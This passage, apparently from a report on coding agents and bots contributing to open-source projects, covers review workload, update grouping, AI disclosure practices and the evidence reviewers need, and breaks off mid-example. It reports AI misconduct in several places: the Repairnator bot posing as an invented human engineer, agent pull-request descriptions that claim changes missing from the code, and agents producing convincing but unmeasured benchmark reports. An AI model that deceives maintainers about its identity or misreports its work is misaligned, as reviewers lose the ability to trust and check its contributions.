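Now suppose the bot puts the same 40 updates into four pull requests of ten, and each pull request takes 35 minutes to review. The maintainer finishes them in 2 hours 20 minutes and has time left for eight pull requests from people.

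Grouping saves time because the maintainer does some of the work only once per pull request, such as opening it, reading the CI results and merging it. Let *a* be the minutes this takes, and *b* the minutes needed to judge each update:

*a* + *b* = 20

*a* + 10*b* = 35

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 9*b* = 15, so *b* is about 1.7 minutes and *a* is about 18.3. In this example, nearly all the time goes to handling the pull request rather than the update itself.

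The drawback of grouping updates is that one bad update makes CI fail for the whole group. If each update has an independent 5% chance of failing, a group of ten passes 60% of the time. At the 24% failure rate from the Greenkeeper study, it passes only 6% of the time. A bot should therefore group low-risk updates and send risky ones separately. Developers in the Dependabot survey requested grouping more often than any other feature, and they also wanted the bot to keep unsafe updates separate.

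A cap on open pull requests limits only how many are waiting at once. With a cap of five, the bot can open another as soon as the maintainer merges or closes one, so a maintainer who tries to keep up can still spend all their available time on the bot. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2026) calls such a cap "a symptom, not a cure". Limiting the maintainer's workload also requires a limit on how many pull requests the bot opens each week.

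Separate pull requests can also use a lot of machine time. Suppose ten updates change the same file, and each merge forces the bot to revise the remaining pull requests and rerun CI on them. The ten need 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 runs, whereas one pull request containing all ten updates needs a single run if it passes.

### Grouping and cooldown in 2026

Dependabot can now group several updates into one pull request, and GitHub recommends doing so. *Tame Dependabot* describes GCToolkit, a Microsoft library for analysing Java memory logs. Dependabot updates made up 92 of its 578 commits, and 61 of those came in the previous 12 months. The project replaced daily checks and separate pull requests with one grouped pull request a month for each type of dependency. It also found that Dependabot had been updating only its automation scripts, so it set Dependabot to update its Java libraries too. GitHub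 gives no counts from after the change.

Another new setting is a cooldown, which makes the bot wait some days after a library's release before proposing it. Dependabot has waited at least three days by default since July 2026, except for security updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The main purpose is to avoid malicious releases. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 attacks on software packages, in which malicious versions of several popular packages were gone within hours.

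Before the default changed, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 had set a cooldown, most often of seven days. The researchers could identify the reason in 92 cases, and security was at least part of the reason in 83. Only six projects adopted a cooldown purely to reduce noise or maintenance work.

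Even so, the projects that adopted a cooldown had received a median of 54 Dependabot pull requests, compared with 19 for the rest. The association remained after Tanaka and colleagues accounted for factors such as the number of contributors. Maintainers may have felt the burden without mentioning it, or heavy users of Dependabot may pay more attention to its settings. The researchers counted pull requests from both before and after adoption, so they can't tell whether cooldowns reduced the number.

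A cooldown should reduce the number of pull requests only when releases come in bursts. If an author publishes three versions in an hour, a bot that waits three days can skip the first two. If the author publishes one version every Monday, the bot still sends one pull request a week, just later.

### Controls for a contributing agent

An agent that contributes to a project regularly should start only after a maintainer has opted in and named someone to review its work. It should begin with one open pull request at a time. The operator can agree on a weekly limit with the maintainers based on how much time they have for reviews. If they have an hour a week and a review takes 20 minutes, the limit is three pull requests. Changes that a reviewer can check together, such as the same correction in ten files, belong in one pull request.

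The agent should hold finished work until its next scheduled slot so it can combine related changes and drop any that the project no longer needs. After an outage, it should resume at its normal rate and not send everything it missed.

Maintainers also need a way to turn an agent off without its operator's help. A project can stop Dependabot's version updates by deleting one file, and Wessel and colleagues note that on Wikipedia any member of the community can turn off a bot at any time. An agent could check for a similar setting before each submission. Defaults matter more than the range of settings, because few people make detailed adjustments. In the cooldown study, 97% of configurations set one general delay, while fewer than 10% used any of the separate delays for different kinds of update.

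Finally, the agent should back off when people ignore it. For example, it could stop submitting new pull requests once one has gone two weeks without a human response, and resume at half the previous rate if somebody answers. He et al. propose a similar approach, in which bots recommend new settings when developers respond more slowly than usual. The student team shows that a bot people like can go quiet because nobody was responsible for reviewing its work. The agent should therefore tell its operator when it stops, so that the operator can ask the maintainers once whether they still want it.

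None of these studies tested the controls by giving them to some projects and withholding them from others. The evidence for the controls is mainly what maintainers complained about, which settings they changed and why they left.

### Where coding agents differ

Maintainers' limited time constrains coding agents as much as it does bots, because the same people read notifications from both. Update suspicion probably carries over too, since a maintainer whose project broke after merging an agent's patch has a reason to distrust the next one.

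Grouping helps much less with an agent's bug fixes. Suppose each of 40 fixes takes five minutes to handle and 15 minutes to understand. Reviewing them separately takes 13 hours 20 minutes. Reviewing them in four groups of ten saves only handling time and still takes 10 hours 20 minutes. That is more than twice the time the maintainer has, and each group mixes unrelated problems, so the agent has to send fewer fixes.

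A cooldown also works differently for coding agents than for dependency-update bots. While a bot waits to propose a new library version, other people are already using that version and may find its faults. No one else uses an agent's patch before the agent submits it, so waiting improves the patch only if the agent or its operator uses the time to check it.

Ignoring a coding agent may harm a project more than ignoring a dependency-update bot. If a maintainer skips one library update, the next one usually includes the same improvements, but an unread bug fix isn't repeated in a later update, so the bug remains.

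The studies of Greenkeeper and Dependabot also cover bots that maintainers had mostly chosen to install. Agents run by outsiders are more like Orthographic Pedant, which maintainers didn't install, so the research on installed bots probably overstates how patient maintainers will be with these agents.

Coding agents can, however, do work that update bots leave to people. *Update from Hell* (2026) collected merged pull requests in which a bot changed a version number and people then had to change the code or tests. An agent that made those changes could fix a failing update. But the maintainer would have to review new code instead of just a version number, which would take longer, so the agent would need a lower weekly limit than the bot.

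The number of senders is a bigger problem. A project installs one or two update bots and controls their settings, but any number of operators can point an agent at it. If ten agents each keep to a limit of two open pull requests, the maintainer has 20 to review, which takes 6 hours 40 minutes at 20 minutes each. An agent should therefore count everything waiting for review, including other people's pull requests, before it adds its own. This won't help if other agents ignore the queue. Only the project or the hosting platform can cap the total.

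## Saying who or what made the change

Many maintainers who accept AI-assisted work still want contributors to disclose it, partly so that they can decide how closely to check it. Yang and colleagues found that projects use disclosure this way because length and polish no longer show how much thought went into a submission. The maintainers of Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for AI-assisted development, write that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". For example, a reviewer who knows that an agent wrote both a fix and its test may want to write a separate test.

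Licensing is another reason to disclose a model's use. If someone complains that a project contains copied code, maintainers who know which changes came from a model can check those first. Reviewers also need to know whom to ask about a change, so a useful disclosure names both the tool and a person who understands the code.

Writing a disclosure takes a minute or two. Contributors may worry less about the time than about reviewers treating them differently, and some projects try to reassure them. Hora and Robbes quote a policy from Electron, a framework for desktop programs, promising that disclosure "is not used to police tool usage".

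### Rules and formats

Of the 281 AI contribution policies that Hora and colleagues studied, 137 (48.8%) require disclosure, 13 (4.6%) explicitly leave it optional, and 131 have no rule about it. Policies that specify where to disclose AI use mostly name the pull request description (68 of 105 mentions) or the commit message (28). Contributors must most often disclose how they used AI (56 of 122 requirements) or which agent they used (40), and less often how much of the work AI did (16) or which model version they used (9).

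Projects have not settled on a shared format, as these examples from Hora and colleagues show.

| Project | Pull request description | Commit message |
|---|---|---|
| RustPython, a Python interpreter | Tool used and extent of AI help | "Assisted-by" line with agent and model; no "Co-authored-by" line |
| Nextcloud, a file-sharing server | Any AI-assisted code, documentation or tests | "Assisted-by" line on each affected commit |
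| Kafka, a data-streaming system | – | "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or a similar line |
| Requests, a Python library for web requests | – | Contributors must remove AI co-author lines |
| Deno, a JavaScript runtime | Any AI use | – |
| Actual Budget, a finance program | A short note if AI wrote a significant portion | – |

Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" line by default. A contributor who leaves that setting on follows Kafka's rule but breaks RustPython's. The objection to listing a tool as a co-author is that an author must answer for the code, which a program can't do. Requests maintainers, for example, want the contributor to "take full ownership of every line". An "Assisted-by" line records the tool without calling it an author. The agent should choose the line before it commits, because changing it later means rewriting the commit.

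Linux kernel developers argued in July 2026 about how much such a line should record. The kernel's rules had asked for the agent's name and model version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and the project almost no information. In a reply on the kernel's mailing list (2026), another developer suggested that the names could help the project find commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model or if a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. The developer couldn't guess whether either would ever matter.

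The next day, Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement, partly because not everyone followed it. In a reply quoted by Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, said he didn't care which name people gave, even an invented one. He only wanted to know that someone had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly. The Linux kernel documentation with Brauner's change still included a request for contributors to add the line, in its shortened form.

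Projects also disagree about how much AI help requires disclosure. Many use words such as "significant" or "meaningful" without defining them. The game engine Godot is more specific and presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial. An agent can avoid the problem by disclosing all AI help.

A few projects ask contributors to choose one of three levels of AI involvement, but they define the levels differently. Suppose an agent writes a patch from a person's detailed instructions, and the person checks it but changes nothing. The PicoClaw project, which develops an AI assistant, would classify the patch as "fully AI-generated". SHAP, a library for explaining model predictions, has instructions for Claude in a file on recording its own involvement, and under those instructions the same patch would count as "assisted". A sentence saying who did what is more useful than either label.

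### Repairnator's invented engineer

*Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot that watched for failing builds in Java projects and tried to fix them before the developers did. The team went further than leaving out a disclosure and submitted the bot's patches from the GitHub account of "Luc Esape", an invented software engineer in their lab. The account had a profile picture and looked like that of a junior developer eager to contribute.

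From February to December 2017, Repairnator analysed 11,523 builds with failing tests and reproduced the failure in 3,551. It found 15 patches that made the tests pass, but each was too late or too poor to compete with a developer's own fix. Over the next six months, developers merged five of its patches. The first was for a copy of GeoWebCache, a program that stores map images. Repairnator found the patch about 50 minutes after the build failed, a member of the Repairnator team checked it and opened the pull request, and the developer merged it 35 minutes later with the comment "Thanks for the patch!"

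Monperrus and colleagues wanted to show that a bot's patches could be as good as a person's. They considered it necessary to disguise the bot as a person because they expected developers to hold a bot to a higher standard, which would have made the comparison unfair. They later revealed the bot's identity on each of its pull requests "for sake of ethics".

The disguise removed any prejudice against bots, but it also gave reviewers false information that they had good reason to use. A maintainer may be patient with a junior developer's patch in the hope that the developer will keep contributing, as Loris Cro describes at Zig, but here there was no developer. The five merges therefore don't show that the code alone would have been enough to get the patches merged. The team also sent no comparable patches under the bot's own name, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the disguise helped.

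A repair bot's patch also raised a legal problem at Eclipse Ditto, a project for connecting devices. A developer explained that the project could accept code only from people who had signed the Eclipse Foundation's contributor agreement. A bot cannot sign an agreement, so the researchers asked whether the bot's operator, its programmers or the designers of the repair algorithm owned the patch and were responsible for it. The project merged the patch after someone completed the Eclipse process, but the paper doesn't say who signed.

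The team and its university mostly treated the disguise as a success. In an interview with Peter Ardell (2018) for a Swedish research programme, Martin Monperrus joked that Luc had been too shy to come out as a robot at first. He said that after the reveal some engineers were impressed and others found the patches very basic, but he mentioned no complaints about the deception. KTH boasted in *Intelligent bot Repairnator joins Eclipse* (2019) that the bot had "fooled the Github community".

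By then Monperrus was arguing that bots should be open about what they are. In *Explainable Software Bot Contributions*, Monperrus (2019) writes that "A good conversation is never anonymous" and that bots should have their own names, preferably those of likeable robots from popular culture. He also wants bots to explain their patches and answer questions, because developers often ignore or reject unexplained patches. His reasons concern cooperation between people and bots, and he doesn't return to whether the disguise was justified.

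### Does disclosure change how reviewers judge a change?

Repairnator's researchers based their fear of prejudice on *Among the Machines* (2016), an experiment on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Murgia and colleagues built a bot that answered questions about error messages, first posing as a human and then openly as a machine. The two versions worked identically but got quite different reactions. However, they ran one after the other, so something besides the label may have changed in between.

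Later experiments reached conflicting results. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises three that found a penalty. In a brain-imaging study by Huang and colleagues, engineers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written. In thirteen experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted others less for disclosing AI use, even if AI had only proofread the work. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

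Butler and colleagues then tested disclosure on 447 Microsoft engineers, of whom 97.8% used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed AI assistance and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosure changed the author's competence rating by −0.03 on the study's standardised scale, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.06. The penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28 on that scale. Reviewers rated the author's competence 0.18 higher when the same code was attributed to a very senior engineer rather than a junior one.

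This is good evidence that colleagues who use AI every day don't much mind when others do. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who notice the disclosure, because the researchers didn't check how many noticed it. If only a third did and the rest were unaffected, the interval for those who noticed would run from about −0.39 to +0.18, which includes the earlier penalty. The engineers also rated code and authors without deciding whether to merge anything, and each supposed author was a colleague who would have to answer for the work, so the result may not apply to a maintainer reviewing a stranger's pull request.

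Disclosing that an agent did the work may also affect reviewers differently from disclosing that a person had AI help. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found this difference when AI systems reviewed scientific papers. Disclosing AI assistance didn't significantly change any system's ratings. Three systems gave lower ratings when the disclosure credited a research agent, and all of them did when it named an AI as the author. These results may not apply to patches, but many open source projects now use AI reviewers too.

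No published experiment seems to have randomly varied disclosure on real pull requests to open source projects. We therefore do not know whether, or how often, disclosure causes maintainers to reject work they would otherwise merge.

Comparing existing pull requests can't settle this. In the Watanabe comparison, projects merged a smaller share of the pull requests labelled as made with Claude Code than of the same developers' other pull requests, but the work also differed. Comparing disclosed with undisclosed AI work would be even harder, because researchers can't reliably identify the undisclosed work. Careful contributors may also be more likely to disclose, as may careless ones who never turned off their agent's default signature.

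Asking maintainers may not help much either. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the avatar on a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so.

### When honesty costs a merge

If disclosure lowers the chance of a merge, honest contributors are at a disadvantage to those who conceal their use of AI. Disclosure is already rare. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight popular scientific Python projects, all of which ask for it. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use. The median among 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask, was 0.43%. Even a high figure may reflect one person's habits. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 disclosed AI use, but one maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 that did. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*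 (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found that 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop disclosed AI use from the start.

An invented example shows when concealment pays. Suppose a patch has a 50% chance of a merge if the contributor hides that an agent wrote it, and 43% if the contributor discloses this. Let *q* be the chance that the maintainers find out. If they simply reject the patch when they do, the two choices are equally good when:

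(1 − *q*) × 0.50 = 0.43

This gives *q* = 0.14, so concealment pays unless the maintainers would catch at least 14% of cases. Now suppose they also ban the contributor, who loses five future merges as a result:

(1 − *q*) × 0.50 − 5*q* = 0.43

The break-even point falls to about 1.3%. Penalties can therefore work even if maintainers rarely detect concealment, but only against people who plan to contribute again under the same name.

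Some projects penalise hiding AI use. Deno has no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests when its maintainers suspect undisclosed use. The maintainers of OWASP's security cheat sheets may close or delete an undeclared AI contribution. Rejecting work on suspicion can wrongly exclude contributors who used no AI, since they have no good way to prove it.

A ban would matter more if a contributor's reputation carried over between projects. The terminal program Ghostty keeps a public list of people who have sent bad AI contributions, and other projects may use it. A mistaken entry on a shared list does more damage, though, and anyone can open a new account to get around a ban. A good record that carried over would give contributors a reason to keep the same name. For an agent, that means one recognisable account with an operator who stays responsible for its work.

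Projects can also give contributors less reason to hide their use of AI by reviewing disclosed work fairly. OpenClaw's maintainers call AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and ask for transparency only so that reviewers know what to look for. The computer-vision library Kornia promises not to punish contributors who misjudge the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated work. But Raskin and colleagues found seven pull requests labelled as slop where the maintainers' reasons included an AI's signature on a commit or a message it had left in the code. If a project that permits AI rejects work for the signature alone, contributors will learn to remove the signature.

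Disclosure is meant to direct scrutiny, though, so fair review can't mean equally close review. If reviewers look harder at disclosed work and find more real faults, its merge rate will fall even if they aren't prejudiced against it. A project can still promise to hold all work to the same standard once someone has checked it.

Agent designers can help by making disclosure automatic wherever the project permits the contribution. Operators would then have to turn disclosure off deliberately to hide what they did, and honest operators would stand out less because many other agents would also disclose by default.

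### Testing tools on other people's projects

Some contributors submit changes to test a tool rather than to improve the project. Raskin and colleagues found 13 pull requests that maintainers flagged as misusing the repository, including one that tried out AI tools on the trading program Freqtrade. Maintainers have to review such a change as if it were a genuine contribution, and its sender may lose interest once the test is over.

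The best-known case of testing maintainers without their consent involved human contributors. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers deliberately flawed patches under false names to see whether reviewers would catch them. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits". In April 2021, after the study became public, Kroah-Hartman announced that the kernel project would stop accepting contributions from the university, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

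Repairnator did less harm, because its patches were meant to fix real failures and a person checked each one first. But in both cases, maintainers spent time on an experiment they hadn't agreed to join and were given false information about who was submitting the patches.

To test only whether an agent can fix bugs, researchers can copy a repository, give the agent an old issue and compare its patch with the one the project merged, which takes none of the maintainers' time. To study how maintainers react to disclosure, they could recruit some who agree to receive agents' pull requests for three months, knowing that a random half won't be identified as an agent's work until the end. Volunteers may review more carefully than usual, but the study would provide the causal evidence that is now missing.

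### What an agent should disclose by default

By default, an agent's pull request should disclose that an agent did the work, who operates the agent, and what a person checked. For the leap-day fix, the operator could write this in the description:

> AI disclosure: ExampleAgent (model Example 4.2) found the cause of this crash and wrote the fix and the test. I operate the agent. I read every changed line, confirmed that the test fails without the fix, and ran the full test suite. I wrote this description myself and will answer questions about the change. – Ana Ruiz

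The commit message would end with "Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:example-4.2". Together these include everything projects commonly ask for, in the two places they usually want it. A project's own template or format takes precedence. If a project forbids AI contributions, disclosing one doesn't make it acceptable.

The operator should write the sentences about human checks, or at least confirm each one. An agent that writes them may describe a review that never happened, which is worse for the maintainer than no disclosure. If the project accepts autonomous agents and nobody has read the code, the disclosure should be just as direct: "An autonomous agent operated by Ana Ruiz opened this pull request. No person has reviewed the code." It should also include a way to reach her.

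## Making a change cheap to review

Even when a contributor discloses who or what made a change, the reviewer still has to find out whether it is right. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining and checking that a contributor leaves to the reviewer. Their survey is the most detailed evidence of what reviewers want before they start, although people don't always review the way they say they do.

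### Who answered the survey

For their survey of reviewers, Rahman and colleagues collected 516 public email addresses of people who had commented on code in AIDev's more popular projects, all of which had received pull requests from agents. They collected another 3,357 addresses from 133 Apache projects and 49 other established GitHub projects, chosen without regard to agent activity. They also posted the survey on LinkedIn. After removing one person who hadn't consented and 21 who had left more than half of the questions blank, they had 239 respondents from 31 countries. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests, and nearly half had reviewed more than 40.

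The respondents aren't a random sample. The response rate would be under 7% even if all 261 replies had come from the 3,873 email addresses, and people with strong feelings about AI contributions may have been more likely to answer. A pull request counted as AI-authored if the reviewer believed AI had produced most of it, and respondents may have judged this differently.

Many questions also offered a fixed list of answers, which can lead people to choose answers they wouldn't have thought of themselves. But before respondents saw the lists of review conditions, they described in their own words how their reviewing had changed. Of the 200 usable answers, 125 mentioned more active checking, such as running the code instead of trusting it because it looked right.

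### The same change from a person and from AI

Each respondent rated how likely they would be to accept eight kinds of change without asking for further explanation, first as a person's work and then as AI-generated. CI had passed in every case. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely", and the shares who rated the AI version lower or higher than the human one.

| Change | Would accept from a person | Would accept from AI | Rated AI lower | Rated AI higher |
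|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% | 13.8% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% | 16.3% |
| Refactoring said to change no behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% | 8.8% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% | 9.6% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% | 6.3% |
| Complex feature logic | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 7.5% |
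| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% | 4.6% |

Ratings dropped by far the most for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, when AI had generated the change. A project's tests rarely cover everything the code does, so a reviewer who accepts a refactor is partly trusting that its author knew what else might break. The drop was small for the riskiest changes because few respondents would accept those from anyone without an explanation. About half still gave code that runs several tasks at once a lower rating if AI had generated it.

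Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. The true effect is probably smaller because the question about AI-generated changes always came second, which invites a contrast, and asked about accepting them without additional *human* explanation, which gives respondents another reason to want one. Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft, where disclosing AI use barely changed how engineers rated code authors, is consistent with this. The effect could still be larger than the gaps, because respondents who wanted to seem fair may have understated their reluctance.

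*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 322 of 438 refactoring pull requests from agents, or 73.5%, so the 19.7% for refactoring also doesn't mean that projects reject most of this work. Reviewers may have asked for an explanation and received a good one. Many of the people merging had probably run the agent themselves, so they already knew what the change was for.

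### What reviewers look for before they start

Respondents could choose several answers when asked what they require before reviewing an AI-authored pull request, and what makes them postpone or skip one.

| Required before review | Share | Reason to postpone or skip | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI or tests pass | 66.5% | Vague or generic AI-generated description | 64.9% |
| Clear description or intent | 56.9% | Very large change that nobody has divided up | 51.0% |
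| Evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% | Changed behaviour without tests | 51.0% |
| Explicit statement of who owns the change | 32.2% | Unfamiliar code with no context or rationale | 46.4% |
| No difference from human-written changes | 19.2% | CI fails and nobody has tried to fix it | 39.7% |

A third also postpone reviewing if the contributor hasn't answered earlier comments, and only 8.4% said they try to review everything regardless of such problems.

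An agent can run the tests, divide a large change and explain what it did. It can't provide someone to maintain the code, so the operator has to maintain it or find someone who will. An outside operator is usually a stranger to the project too, but can at least give their name and explain how they use the software.

Promises and reputation seem to count for little. When respondents rated what would make a newcomer's AI-authored pull request credible, 81.2% said that testing evidence beyond "it works for me" would be highly or extremely influential. Only 23.4% said this of an active GitHub profile, and 21.3% of a stated intention to keep contributing. These results need not contradict Loris Cro's argument that Zig reviews newcomers' work in the hope that they will stay, because a maintainer can care whether someone will stay and still give little weight to a promise that is easy to make.

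### What agents' descriptions leave out

A neatly laid out description does not seem to matter much. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured features such as headings, lists and polite phrases in the 33,596 pull request descriptions in AIDev's popular subset. Agents with more structured descriptions got faster responses and had their pull requests closed or merged sooner. But Codex was the only agent that used headings and lists often, and its median pull request was closed or merged after 0.02 hours, about 72 seconds. Few people could read a description and review the code in that time, so the speed more likely comes from developers merging their own agents' work. Cursor mostly wrote plain text and received the highest share of negative comments, yet it had the second-highest merge rate.

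The accuracy of the description matters more. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 closed pull requests on how well each description matched the size of the change, the types of file it touched and the kind of task. 406 of them (1.7%) scored badly, though in a hand-checked sample the score missed almost half of the misleading descriptions. Projects merged 28.3% of the 406 and 80.0% of the others. When the researchers read 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong, the most common fault was claiming changes that weren't in the code (45.4%). In refactoring pull requests, the most common fault was leaving out significant changes (40.5%).

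Much of the gap in merge rates comes from Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 badly described pull requests. Projects merged only eight of those 234. Many were probably unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, projects merged about 62% of the badly described pull requests and 83% of the others. The difference is still large, but it may arise because agents that misdescribe their code also write worse code.

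Most agents' descriptions do match the code, as *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* reports that agents described individual commits better than people did, but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse, scoring 0.86 to people's 0.88 on a scale where 1 means the description and the commit messages have the same meaning. This difference is too small to matter much. An agent could also score well by repeating its commit messages without explaining why the project needs the change.

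Many reviewers in the survey lacked that explanation. Of the 195 usable answers about how communication had changed, 74 mentioned having to ask for or reconstruct the intent and context of AI-authored changes. The survey and the repository studies both indicate that agents describe what they changed fairly well, but reviewers still need to know why they changed it.

### Why passing tests is weak evidence

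Half of the survey's respondents postpone reviewing behaviour changes that lack tests, yet including tests doesn't seem to raise agents' merge rates. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* that the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. For four of the five agents, merge rates with and without tests differed by at most four percentage points. For Devin, the rate was 44.1% with tests and 60.6% without.

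These figures don't show that reviewers ignore tests. Pull requests with tests were much larger, and projects merge large changes less often. For Copilot, the median was 323 changed lines with tests and 49 without. Many of the pull requests without tests changed only documentation, which doesn't need them. Operators who merge their own agents' work may also care less about tests than a stranger would.

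Agents now often include tests, and the bigger problem is what those tests check. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared merged pull requests within 391 Java projects up to April 2026. For changes of the same size in the same project, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times higher if an agent had taken part.

CI can pass without running the changed code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites of projects that had merged agents' work in 2025. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents added in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the added lines. When agents also changed tests, the share of new lines tested rose in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the Java changes had no room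 for improvement, but many of the new Python tests ran other code and missed the agent's own changes. In both languages, the largest gaps were in error handling, where a fix for the leap-day crash might go.

Newer agents write better tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the tests from 240 projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. On average, the agents' tests caught more deliberately planted bugs than the original human-written tests, though the advantage shrank in larger projects. But in 11.1% of 675 Codex runs, the final tests had faults such as requiring behaviour the agent had recognised as wrong.

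The agents in that experiment tested code that people had written, whereas a contributing agent tests its own code and may repeat its mistakes in the tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents series of 20 programming requests and checked each result with hidden tests. The agents, which included ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. When models reviewed finished code, 53% of their judgments about whether it worked were correct, about the same as a coin toss. A reviewer therefore learns little from an agent's statement that all tests pass or that it has checked its own work.

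A well-written explanation is also weak evidence that a patch is correct, because a model can write one for a wrong patch. Reviewers need evidence they can check without trusting the agent.

For a bug fix, the contributor can provide a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) says, "That test should fail if you revert the implementation." *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains agents to write tests, likewise accepts a new test only if it fails on the unfixed code. The contributor should include both results in the pull request and say where the expected behaviour comes from, such as a maintainer's comment or the manual. Otherwise the test may show only that the code now does what the agent guessed the project wanted.

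The test also has to give the same result every time. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agents' tests were about as strict as people's but more likely to behave unpredictably, for instance because they used random numbers without fixing the seed. Maintainers then have to investigate CI failures unrelated to the change under review.

### Evidence for each kind of change

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents what rule they would change in their teams. In 57 of the 171 usable answers, respondents proposed asking for evidence suited to the kind of change instead of asking for tests in general. The table is based mainly on the examples respondents gave.

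| Change | Evidence to include | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | A test with its results before and after the fix | Whether the test detects the bug |
| Refactoring | Results of the old and new code on the same inputs | Whether behaviour changed in ways the project's tests miss |
| Performance | A benchmark with the machine, data, command and results before and after | Whether the gain is real and matters in normal use |
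| Database | A query plan, the size of the table and a rollback note | Whether the change will be slow on real data, and how to undo it |
| User interface | Screenshots before and after, plus screen-reader output if accessibility is affected | What users will see or hear, without building the program |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | Records from a test under heavy load | Whether errors appear when many tasks run together |
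| Login and permissions | A list of the attacks considered, and approval from the person responsible for that code | Whether anyone has considered how an attacker could misuse the change |

A query plan is the database's list of the steps it will take to answer a query. It can show, for example, that a query which is instant on 100 test records would have to read all ten million records in a real table.

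For refactoring, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes differential fuzzing, in which a program runs the old and new code on many generated inputs and compares the results. A mismatch proves that behaviour changed. If there is no mismatch, the reviewer knows only that the two versions agree on the inputs tried.

The evidence offered for performance changes is often incomplete. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 agent and 1,130 human performance pull requests. About four in five in each group included some argument or measurement to support the change, but only about half of those gave a figure. Among agent pull requests with such support, the share that relied mainly on benchmarks rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later,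 when the human share was 58.7%.

A benchmark can also omit a change's drawbacks. Storing results for reuse makes a program faster but usually takes more memory. Of 96 such changes with a reported gain in speed or a similar benefit, only 17 also had a reported increase in memory use. Peng and colleagues caution that agents may have learned to write convincing benchmark reports without measuring any better. This is a good reason to include the exact command, so that the reviewer or their agent can repeat the measurement.

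*Merged, Not Measured* found that evidence like this had no detectable effect on merging. The evidence may still save reviewers time, but no study seems to have measured how much.

A log of how the agent worked can also help reviewers, especially when used selectively. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers examine 339 agent-written changes with and without this log. The reviewers found 23.0% of the known problems from the code alone, 25.9% with the full log, and between 27.1% and 30.4% with four more selective ways of using it. The list of known problems was AI-generated, and the study didn't test human reviewers, who would probably have little patience for a full log.

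In one log, an agent adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data into typed objects, assumed that developers' custom conversion rules would still work. The AI reviewer tested this and found that the new code ignored those rules. An agent should therefore list the assumptions its change depends on and test each one before it opens the pull request.

### One refactor, described twice

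Suppose the date library has three functions that read dates: one for single dates, one for dates with times and one for date ranges. Each has its own copy of the leap-year rule. An agent replaces all three copies with one shared function and opens a pull request with this description:

> Refactor date parsing module
>
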